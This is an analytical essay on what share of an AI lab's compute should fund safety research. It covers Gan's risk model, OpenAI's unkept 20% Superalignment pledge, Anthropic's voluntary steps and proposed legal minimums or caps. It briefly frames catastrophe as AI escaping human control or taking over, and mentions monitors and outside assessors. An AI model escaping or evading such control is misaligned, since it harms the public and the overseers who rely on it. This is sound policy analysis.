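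Dean and Larsen would also take the compute from capability research, mainly to slow it down. In their example, capability R&D falls from 64 to 19 percent of a lab's compute. Of the 45 percentage points freed, about 31 go to serving customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers, and 7 to R&D with minimal effects on capability. This minimal-effect R&D rises from 6 to 37 percent of all R&D, enough to meet a one-third target. Even with no extra compute, its share would have risen to 17 percent because the rest of R&D shrank. A lab can therefore move towards a target stated as a share of R&D without doing more safety research.

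### What Gan's model calculates

None of these proposals includes an estimate of how much danger the extra compute would remove. Gan's model does, although it relies on assumed risks. It covers one lab's progress from the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's name for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, with the shares fixed at 50, 5 and 45 percent, this takes the lab 18 months.

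The pace of capability research is

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. F is the capability the lab has reached, from 0 at the start to 1 at the endpoint. φ(F) measures how much a model of that capability helps with research. With the same compute, research at the endpoint is ten times as fast as at the start. The exponent ε determines how strongly the pace of research responds to compute.

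Gan sets ε to one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. A lab that gives up half of its research compute therefore slows by only 29 percent, because (1/2)^(1/2) is about 0.71.

The delay is also smaller than one might expect, because compute keeps growing. With ε at one half, the lab's research capacity doubles every 12 months. In 18 months at full speed it accumulates 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 units of research capacity. A lab working at 71 percent of the pace must continue until

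0.71 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83,

which happens at t = 22.1 months. Halving capability research therefore delays the endpoint by 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan shows that starting late can free even more compute. A lab that starts a year late has four times as many chips, so it can follow the original path, exactly a year behind, with one eighth of its compute instead of half.

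### Danger, knowledge and limits on the sacrifice

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan divides the danger into state risk and step risk. State risk builds up every month that the lab has an AI system of a given capability, because the system could escape or be misused at any point in that time. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger system is dangerous in itself, however quickly the lab does it. Slower research therefore increases state risk but doesn't change step risk.

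Safety research builds knowledge, S, that reduces both. The risk per month is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S),

where h is state risk and k is step risk. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later hazard. Knowledge grows each month by

0.086 × [1/2 + 1/2 × √(s/5%)],

where s is the safety share. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, for example because the lab learns from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

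Even so, these numbers are optimistic. Knowledge halves the hazard of any given model every 16 months even with no safety compute, every 8 months with 5 percent of compute for safety, and every 6 months with 14.8 percent.

Gan then supposes that a regulator wants to minimize the probability of catastrophe within two limits. The first is a service budget, which caps how much customers may lose. In the baseline, the cap is 11.5 percent of the value they would have received before the endpoint, or about two months of average service. The second is a deadline, which prevents any capability from arriving more than 12 months late and stands in for a rival who could overtake the lab.

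The value customers get grows with the square root of their compute, so their first chips are worth more than their last. Cutting their share from 45 to 35.2 percent reduces that value by 1 − √(35.2/45), or 11.5 percent. Using the whole service budget therefore frees 9.8 points of compute and raises the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent. If the lab holds that share constant, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

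Gan's equations can also be applied to the other proposed shares. Gan reports the results in the first two rows below, and the rest follow from the same equations.

| Safety share of all compute | Who gives up the extra compute | What customers lose before the endpoint | Catastrophe probability, starting from 75% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (start) | nobody | nothing | 75% | 25% |
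| 14.8% (Gan's baseline budget) | customers | 11.5% of services | 58% | 16% |
| 18.3% (a third of R&D) | capability research | better models arrive up to 1.8 months late | 47% | 12% |
| 25% (a third of R&D, or ptd's quarter) | customers | 25% of services | 46% | 12% |
| 33.3% (a third of everything) | customers | 39% of services | 39% | 10% |

A larger share always lowers the risk in this model, so the choice among the rows depends on how much service or time people will give up. The two ways of giving safety a third of R&D lead to almost the same risk, although one uses over a third more safety compute. The other makes up the difference by slowing capability research, which gives knowledge more time to accumulate before each dangerous capability arrives.

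### When customers should pay

Capabilities arrive on their original dates if customers give up the compute, but later if capability research does. That delay gives knowledge more time to grow, but it also keeps the lab at each level of danger for longer. On balance, in Gan's baseline, a point of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers.

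Taking compute from research can also make customers lose more service than taking it from them directly, for the same reduction in hazard. Each percentage point taken from research delays the endpoint by 0.11 months. After the endpoint, the lab no longer needs chips for capability research. If customers can use all of those chips, their share rises to 95 percent, and the delay postpones that increase. In that case, taking compute from customers removes 0.084 of hazard per unit of service lost, while taking it from research removes 0.062.

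But customers may be unable to use the freed chips, for instance because the company built them into data centres designed for training. Customers' share then stays at 45 percent, and delay affects them only because better models arrive later. In this case, taking compute from research removes 0.111 of hazard for each unit of service lost, so it sacrifices less service than taking compute from customers for the same reduction in hazard. The best constant division is 40.7 percent for capability research, 14.3 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. It lowers the probability of catastrophe to 55 percent, compared with 58 percent when the compute for safety comes from customers.

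If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the endpoint, they should provide all the extra safety compute. If they could use less, capability research should provide some of it too.

A larger safety share favours taking more of the compute from capability research, because each percentage point taken from customers hurts them more as their share shrinks. Once customers have to give up about 30 percent of their services, taking compute from capability research does less harm, even if every freed chip could be used. On this basis customers could provide all the compute for ptd's 25 percent, but some of the compute for Hinton's third should come from capability research.

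Giving up compute here means losing services or receiving them later. The model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers, shareholders or taxpayers would bear the financial cost.

### Why the safety compute should come early

The lab can do better with the same service budget by changing the safety share over time. In Gan's best customer-funded plan, safety starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share then falls in steps, returning to 5 percent when the lab is halfway to the capability endpoint. This plan lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent, or to 14 percent if that probability starts at 25 percent.

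A simpler plan does nearly as well. The safety share is 25.8 percent until the lab is three tenths of the way to the endpoint and 5 percent after that, which gives a risk of 52 percent. The early phase takes up most of the time because progress is slow at first. On Gan's timetable, the lab is three tenths of the way after about 12 of the 18 months and halfway after about 15.

The earlier the lab gains knowledge, the more danger that knowledge protects against. Customers also lose less early on, because the early chips run weaker models and there are fewer of them. The lab's compute grows eightfold in 18 months, so 20 percent of it at the start is as many chips as 2.5 percent at the end.

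The second reason rests on the questionable assumption that learning depends on the share of compute, not the number of chips. Under this assumption, the lab learns as much from using a third of its small early stock as from using a third of a stock eight times as large. If the part of safety research that uses compute grew with the square root of the lab's total, growth in compute would no longer favour early safety work, though the other reasons would remain.

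Gan also assumes that better models make capability research ten times as fast by the endpoint, but in the baseline they don't speed up safety research at all. Gan finds that waiting could be better only if safety research became more than 3.16 times as productive over the period. Gan tested a threefold rise, which is not enough, but a tenfold rise might be. If AI helps safety research as much as capability research, the case for spending early becomes much weaker.

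A lab would also need enough worthwhile work to run on all those chips, and in Anthropic's 2026 alignment experiments, good tests were scarcer than compute. A lab that raised safety's share from 5 percent to over a third in one step might spend its first months running experiments of little value. The model leaves out this delay, so the gain from starting early is probably smaller than it estimates, unless the lab prepares beforehand.

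### How much the probabilities mean

The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also uses a lower starting figure of 25 percent, which is Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Surveys of experts report medians of 5 to 10 percent. The falls from 75 to 51 percent and from 25 to 14 percent are not estimates of what would happen at a real lab.

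The two falls reflect the same proportional cut in hazard, so the second does not confirm the first. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When the probability falls from 75 to 51 percent, H falls from 1.39 to 0.71. When the probability starts at 25 percent, H falls from 0.29 to 0.15. The plan removes about 49 percent of the cumulative hazard in both cases.

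How much hazard the safety share removes depends mostly on how productive safety research is, and Gan has no measurement of that. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and sets the rate of learning to match. If the pause would lower the risk only to 50 percent, the best customer-funded plan leaves a risk of 58 percent instead of 51. If the pause would lower it to 30 percent, the plan leaves 43 percent.

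Other assumptions matter even more. If the journey is slowed to 36 months and the dangers are adjusted to keep the risk at full speed at 75 percent, the plan lowers the risk to 25 percent, because knowledge has twice as long to build up. If safety research were only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stayed the same, the risk at full speed would be 98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent would lower it only to 97 percent. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends at the endpoint, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger instead continued at its endpoint rate until further knowledge reduced it, the same constant share would leave a risk of over 99 percent.

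The advice about who should give up compute changes less when the assumptions change. Gan varied how the danger divides between state and step risk, how late it arrives, what a pause would achieve, and how likely catastrophe is at full speed. The dividing line stayed between 61.8 and 65.3 percent.

The result changes much more if safety research hardly works. If it is less than about 16 percent as productive as assumed, taking compute from capability research removes less hazard than taking it from customers. If safety research taught the lab nothing, moving compute to it from capability research would make a catastrophe more likely, because the lab would spend longer with each dangerous model. Anyone who wants to get compute for safety research by slowing capability research therefore needs confidence that the safety research works, or another reason to want the delay.

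Gan also shows how a model of this kind can produce a false gain. Suppose customers' share of compute returns to 45 percent after the endpoint, while a lab that slows down just before it may give them 93 percent. The best two-stage plan then appears to lower the risk to 39 percent within the same service budget, by having the lab stay short of the endpoint for longer and give customers much more compute there. Gan rejects this result because a lab that could serve customers with those chips before the endpoint could also do so afterwards.

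### Safety work that also advances capability

A spillover is a gain in capability that results from safety work. Gan tests a case in which each unit of safety compute advances capability by the same amount as 0.2 units of capability research. In that case, raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.5 percent by taking the compute from customers speeds up capability research by nearly 2 percent, and the lab reaches the endpoint about six days earlier.

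With that constant share, the spillover's direct effect is to raise the probability of catastrophe slightly, from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. Its indirect effect is larger. Customers get better models slightly sooner, so the regulator uses less of the service budget than expected. A regulator who had known about the spillover could have used the rest for more safety research and lowered the risk by a further 5.4 percentage points.

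Gan compared 13 possibilities for how safety research works, ten of them without spillovers into capabilities. In those ten, a regulator who fixed a constant share in advance did at most 0.28 points worse than one who knew which possibility was true. With spillovers, the gap was up to 5.9 points at the baseline budget. So a government would gain little by waiting to set a share until it knows how productive safety research is, but it could gain a good deal by learning which projects also improve capabilities.

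How dual-purpose work is classified also affects who appears to give up compute. Under Dean and Larsen's broad definition of capability research, a lab could not count such work toward a safety target. If the lab also had to cap capability research, it might have to cut dual-purpose work. Gan's calculation gives some support to keeping it, since a modest spillover raised the risk only slightly, but that result is for a lab whose rivals don't respond. One lab's faster progress could push others to hurry, which the calculation can't account for because it uses a fixed 12-month deadline.

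### How a lab's real division can reverse the answer

Gan's starting shares are assumptions, and the research share matters most. Because of diminishing returns, losing one percentage point of compute slows a large research programme less than a small one. If the research share is above 64 percent, capability research should give up some of the compute even if customers could use every freed chip. If it is below 42 percent, the compute should come from customers even if they couldn't use any of the freed chips. Between 42 and 64 percent, the answer depends on how much compute customers could use after the endpoint.

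OpenAI's R&D share was about 75 percent in 2024, above the upper limit, and about 50 percent in 2025, between the limits. Anthropic may have moved the other way, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that, on those accounts, extra safety compute should come from capability research. That is reasonable but not certain, because capability research is only part of the 73 percent and may be below 64 percent.

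Anthropic's filing also says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. Gan infers that the company already sells less inference than customers would buy, and that it values research chips above the revenue they would earn serving customers. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would value research chips less than Anthropic does, and would take chips from research before rationing customers further.

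Evidence about customers also supports taking compute from research. Gan assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of compute, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. If value grew with the fourth root, so that customers' last chips were worth much less than their first, research should give up some of the compute whatever happened after the endpoint. If value grew with the three-quarter power, customers should give up compute in either case. Gan cites short-run estimates of how customers respond to the price of AI tokens, which imply returns that diminish even faster than the fourth root. Over a longer period, customers may find more uses for cheap inference, and the estimates would then overstate the case for taking compute from research.

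The main argument on the other side is that AI may do the research itself. Gan's exponent of one half is close to the 0.45 in Greenblatt's formula, but the exponent rises towards 1 if chips also supply the labour. Gan finds that above 0.85, customers should give up compute even if they could not use the freed compute, because cutting research then causes longer delays. The model begins when AI has just automated software engineering, so a high exponent is quite plausible.

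A lab could easily have both a high exponent and a large research share. By Gan's formula, with an exponent of 1 and a research share of 73 percent, each point taken from capability research would delay the endpoint by about 0.10 months, close to the baseline's 0.11 because the two changes roughly cancel. The choice would again depend on how much compute customers could use after the endpoint.

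## Do companies keep promises to spend compute on safety?

The simplest way to get more compute for safety is for a company to promise it. OpenAI did so on 5 July 2023, and no other frontier lab seems to have publicly promised safety a definite share of its compute before or since. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. The team's leaders planned to rely on alignment bootstrapping, with an automated alignment researcher running on vast amounts of compute.

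Leike said this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Whether he was right depends on how one reads the sentence.

### What 20 percent could mean

The compute OpenAI had "secured to date" was a fixed amount, while its supply was growing about fourfold a year. Press reports didn't make this difference clear. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of all the compute the company would have by 2027.

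The timetable was unclear even to the team. For the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work. One of them said nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's chips show how much these readings differ. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much compute it had secured, so the table uses the 100,000 H100 equivalents it had at the end of 2023 as a rough substitute.

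| Reading of the pledge | Chips for alignment, end of 2023 | End of 2025 | Share of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 compute, every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 compute, every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.06% |
| 20% of all compute, as it grows | 20,000 | 340,000 | 20% |

On every reading but the last, the pledge would have become a small part of OpenAI's compute use even if the company had kept it in full. At 5 percent a year, the whole four-year pledge comes to 20,000 H100 equivalents running for one year. All the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do that much work in a little over four days.

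OpenAI defined the work somewhat better. The 20 percent was for aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI said was in addition to its existing work on making ChatGPT and other current models safe. But the company also expected many teams to contribute, from inventing methods to "scaling them up to deployment", so it could have counted compute that the Superalignment team did not use. The announcement did not provide for progress reports or for outsiders to check them.

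### What the team received

Kahn's sources all said that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. The company's leaders routinely refused the team's flex requests, even though the team had far less compute than promised. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

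Internal politics probably worsened the team's trouble getting compute. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team with nobody senior enough to win an argument over compute. Five sources said the problem grew after that, though another said it had existed from the start.

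Both leaders of the OpenAI team left in May 2024. One of them, Leike, wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year into its planned four years, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him, said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. That research strategy is defensible, but it doesn't explain what happened to the promised 20 percent of compute.

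Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on when the compute was due. If it owed 20 percent in the first year, it clearly did. If it could leave most of the compute to the fourth year, it had not yet broken the promise in May 2024, though a company planning to do that would be unlikely to disband the team in the first year. The fourth year runs until July 2027, and OpenAI now has so much compute that about 1 percent of it would cover the 17 percent in the table's third row. OpenAI may be meeting that version of the pledge today, but outsiders can't tell.

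### What companies have promised since

In its later statements, OpenAI did not commit to a specific amount of compute for safety. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, the company said it was increasing the compute it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also wrote that it would "invest aggressively" in alignment research. It did make one concrete choice about allocation. Many workloads involving its unreleased model Astra had to stop until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which for a few weeks may have helped safety teams more than a promised percentage of compute.

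Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have made no public promise of a share of compute for safety.

Anthropic has made more commitments than the others, but it has also withdrawn one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to require it to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance that the risks were under control. The third version of the policy, released in February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces an exchange about this between Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin also complained that Anthropic was using a lot of its internal compute to speed up AI research. Amodei called that ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and said the policy change was necessary for flexibility. He also listed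 costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as delaying Mythos and blocking dangerous biological requests very strictly. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argues that labs should improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment. He calls current models a "gold mine" and argues that an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He also writes that Anthropic has always put "a substantial fraction" of its efforts into studying and addressing risks. Five days later, the company published its estimate that safety took 6 percent of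 R&D compute. The two statements are compatible, since effort includes people's work as well as compute, but the compute figure is far more useful for tracking whether safety's share grows.

The only step Anthropic promised in September to take on its own was to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. It had begun working with them by the end of November, so it has at least started to keep that promise.

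Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on 30 November and added several voluntary steps:

- Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and protect its weights from theft.
- It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. This is an experiment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.
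- It plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety, as Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports.

These steps are stated in weeks, days and people, and none of them reserves any chips. A delay does free some temporarily. Suppose the postponed run would have used 200,000 H100 equivalents. Over six weeks, those chips could provide as much compute as Anthropic's safety research uses in about eight months at the July rate. But Anthropic could also use them for other capability research. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one set of models and would now use the compute for their later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose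 such a public deception.

The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days if other research continues, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait is a less conspicuous promise, but it has a larger effect in the same model, provided that the experiment continues. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

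OpenAI said on the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. Each company may have felt freer to slow down because the other was doing so, but both also had security problems to fix that autumn.

### Why going first is expensive

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if everyone at the company cares about the danger.

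Suppose one of five equal companies moves 20 percent of its compute to safety research. This costs it $1 billion a year. It loses $0.4 billion in the value of the computing and $0.6 billion in business that goes to its four rivals in equal parts. The research lowers the expected damage from AI accidents by $3 billion. The public gets $2 billion of this benefit, and the five companies get $0.2 billion each. The company that moved its compute therefore loses a net $0.8 billion, while everyone else is better off.

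If all five move, no customers change sides. Each company then pays $0.4 billion and gains $1 billion from the combined research.

| One company's result, per year | The other four don't move | The other four move |
|---|---|---|
| It moves 20% of its compute | −$0.8 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| It doesn't | 0 | +$1.4 billion |

The company earns $0.8 billion more by keeping its compute where it is, whatever the others do. But if all five moved theirs, each would be better off and the public would gain $10 billion. Even a company that made its promise sincerely faces this incentive to break it at every quarterly budget meeting, which is roughly what Kahn's sources describe.

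Whether a company goes ahead alone depends on how much of the benefit it keeps. In the example, it would need to receive at least $1 billion of the $3 billion. Research is less likely to meet this condition, because other labs can use published findings. OpenAI intended others to use its findings in 2023, when it said it would share them broadly and saw the safety of other companies' models as part of its job. A lab that monitors its own agents keeps more of the benefit, because it mostly prevents its own accidents. OpenAI accepted the cost of its new monitoring soon after the Hugging Face breach. The contrast with its 2023 pledge suggests that companies will pay for protection more readily than for research.

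### Reasons to spend the compute anyway

Customers pay for some safety work. A business won't give a coding agent access to its databases if the agent sometimes deletes them, so research that makes agents reliable can bring in enough revenue to cover its compute costs. This encourages companies to do safety work that also improves their current products, but gives them little reason to study how to control systems that nobody can buy yet, which was the purpose of the 2023 pledge.

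Staff can push for the rest. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice just to seem a good fit, which would mislead rivals about what matters to recruits.

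Employees also know what to ask for. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that valuable employees can get a reluctant company to agree to safety measures and, because they work there, can see whether it follows through. Pressure from people who know less is riskier, because the company will do whatever satisfies them most easily. A company asked for a bigger safety share of its compute can simply relabel projects. Even well-informed pressure failed at OpenAI. Sutskever and Leike were very senior, but they and at least six other safety researchers lost their influence inside the company when they left.

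Liability gives a company another reason to spend compute on safety. In Part 2 Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not excuse them. A lab that expects to defend itself in court would want records showing that it gave its safety teams the chips they asked for, since records of refused requests would count heavily against it. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and nobody could sue after a permanent loss of human control, so liability encourages spending against moderate accidents much more than against the worst ones. Amodei says liability is not enough without regulation.

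Expected regulation may currently be the strongest reason to keep these promises. A company that thinks a rule is coming can adapt early, while it can still choose how, and can show legislators a version it can accept. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start on following the law he proposes. If rivals will soon have to do the same, the company in the example loses the $0.6 billion of business for about a year instead of indefinitely. A company that stops expecting the rule loses much of its reason to keep the promise.

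### What a checkable promise must contain

The weaknesses of the 2023 pledge make it fairly clear what a better one would need. Each requirement in the table settles a question that somebody would have had to answer before saying whether OpenAI had kept its word.

| Requirement | Question it settles | OpenAI's 2023 pledge |
|---|---|---|
| A named total | 20 percent of how many chip-hours? | Partly met: compute "secured to date", with no amount or unit |
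| A start date and schedule | How much is due by when? | Partly met: four years from July 2023, with no yearly amounts |
| A definition of safety work | Which projects count? | Partly met: aligning superintelligence, by any team |
| A reporting interval | When must the company show its figures? | Missing |
| An outside check | Who confirms them? | Missing |
| A cost for breach | What does the company lose if it falls short? | Missing |

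The total should count chip-hours used over a period, because a company can own chips without letting the safety team run anything on them. It should also grow with the company, unless the promise is explicitly for a fixed amount. The company should report at least as often as it sets its compute budgets. OpenAI set its budgets quarterly, so if it had reported annually, it could have cut the safety team's chips several times before anyone outside found out.

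In 2023 and 2024, only employees could check whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge, and departing staff had to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known of this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its exit documents. Kahn's sources still insisted on anonymity, some for fear of losing their shares.

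OpenAI and Anthropic now both have outside assessors working inside them who could better check how much compute goes to safety. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors, to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI could add compute to that list without much trouble. Anthropic already intends to let evaluators monitor the compute shares it measures, though it has not promised to keep any share above a set level.

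The cost for breach has to outweigh what the company gains by breaking its word. If that gain is g and the chance that a checker detects the breach is p, the penalty L must satisfy

p × L > g.

In the example with five companies, g is $0.8 billion a year. If an auditor would catch 80 percent of breaches, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion. If the only check is a journalist with good sources who would catch 20 percent, it has to exceed $4 billion. Bad publicity alone seems to fall well short of that. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in the two years after the end of 2023, despite the Fortune article. A company could instead place money with a third party, which would pay that money to outside safety researchers if the company missed its target. Or the company could agree to cut its capability research in the next quarter by twice the shortfall.

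Withdrawing a promise also has to count as breaking it. Anthropic's old commitment to pause was much more detailed than OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, but Anthropic could remove it by publishing a new version of its policy. If a company had to give a year's notice before weakening a promise, it would keep some flexibility but couldn't drop the promise as soon as keeping it became expensive.

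## Could a government require a minimum share?

A law could remove much of the cost of going first, because every company would have to follow the same rule at the same time. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to pace AI, which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability:

- a pause, in which companies stop improving their frontier models, for example because the law makes them use all of their compute to serve outside customers;
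- compute minimums, under which a company uses at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research;
- a model lag, under which a company may use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training the model at least nine months earlier;
- a risk ceiling, under which no company may create more than, say, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

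The group would introduce these roughly in order, but would use either the compute minimums or the model lag, not both. It sees the pause as a stopgap. A lab could generate training data before the pause began and keep making inference cheaper while it lasted. If all compute went to customers, none would be left for safety research. The group thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be best, but it would take the most preparation.

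### Two minimums for two purposes

The compute minimums leave at most 5 percent of a lab's compute for capability research. Most of the rest stays commercial so that companies can keep earning money from their chips. The change would still be large. Paying customers recently accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, so the company would probably have to cut its prices to fill 70 percent of its chips with commercial work.

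Serving customers can also contribute to capability research. A lab could sell model access to a company that uses the model to produce training data and sends the data back, or it could train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on any data they retain from serving customers.

The customer minimum slows capability research, while the safety minimum provides compute for safety research. The table applies various rules to the lab in Gan's model. It assumes the lab protects its capability research as far as the rule allows and never cuts safety below 5 percent.

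| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| At least 70% for customers | 25% | 5% | 70% |
| At least 25% for safety | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Both minimums | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| At most 15% for capability research | 15% | 5% | 80% |

A government that wants both more time and more safety research has to legislate for both. A 25 percent safety minimum alone would not slow capability research, because the lab could take all the compute from what it uses to serve customers. A 15 percent cap on capability research would slow the lab considerably, but it would not add any compute to safety.

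The AI Futures Project would begin by requiring companies to devote about 5 percent of their compute to safety, a share small enough to do little harm even if they used all of it for capability research. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. If the results were good, the government would raise the minimum towards 25 percent. Companies would have to publish the research, so they would gain little by disguising capability work as safety work.

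### How much delay the rules would bring

The AI Futures Project modelled the two minimums from the moment a lab has an Automated Coder. It assumed that capability research used its full 5 percent, and that spillover from safety research was equivalent to another 5 percent. The model therefore treats the lab as if it used 10 percent of its compute for capability research.

Under Gan's equations, going from the Automated Coder to the endpoint would take 18 months without regulation, about 33 months with 5 percent of compute in capability research, and about 28 months with 10 percent. A spillover worth 5 percent of compute would therefore cancel about a third of the delay.

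In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a simpler rule that would cap capability compute at 15 percent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

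A simple calculation shows why a constant cap might gain about a year. Dean and Larsen's invented lab puts 64 percent of its compute into capability research. If its total compute doubles every six months, 15 percent of its compute after 12 to 13 months equals 64 percent of its compute when the cap began. Gan's equations give a delay of about 9 months if the cap starts at the Automated Coder, or nearly 12 months if the pace of research is proportional to compute. These figures are only a partial check, because Gan took the 18-month timetable from the AI Futures Project.

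Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives a more independent estimate. With research labour unchanged, cutting capability compute from 64 to 15 percent would slow progress to 52 percent of its former pace. If AI did all the research, so that labour shrank along with compute, the pace would fall to 23 percent. The formula doesn't account for the lab also having less compute to train the models themselves.

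Tadepalli uses the formula to reinterpret METR's finding that Anthropic's research has accelerated. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. But if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. After allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI and concludes that the result favours rules restricting R&D compute. These are all estimates from models, since no one has yet observed a frontier lab cutting its capability compute by three quarters.

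### Most of the delay comes early

The AI Futures Project objects to a constant share because most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and smarter AIs could help with alignment and governance.

A minimum share could delay a lab unevenly. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan simulates minimums that leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research, which lengthens development from 18 months to 30. By Gan's equations, about 11 of the 12 extra months come before the lab is halfway to the endpoint in capability. The second half takes just under 4 months instead of 3, although it accounts for three quarters of the danger when the lab runs at full speed.

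Whether this is a serious defect depends on how safety research works. In Gan's baseline, early safety knowledge protects every later model, so a month's pause helps most at the start. After about month 16, a pause does more harm than good because the lab is waiting with a model that is already dangerous. For a year-long pause with extra safety research, starting immediately is best even if stronger models eventually make safety research three times as productive. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless. The best start is then around month 9, and waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe by a further 3 percentage points.

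The AI Futures Project's objection is therefore strongest if people will learn little about future systems from current safety research. The group also acknowledges that time spent at lower capability levels may still be better if rivals can easily steal or copy a lab's models.

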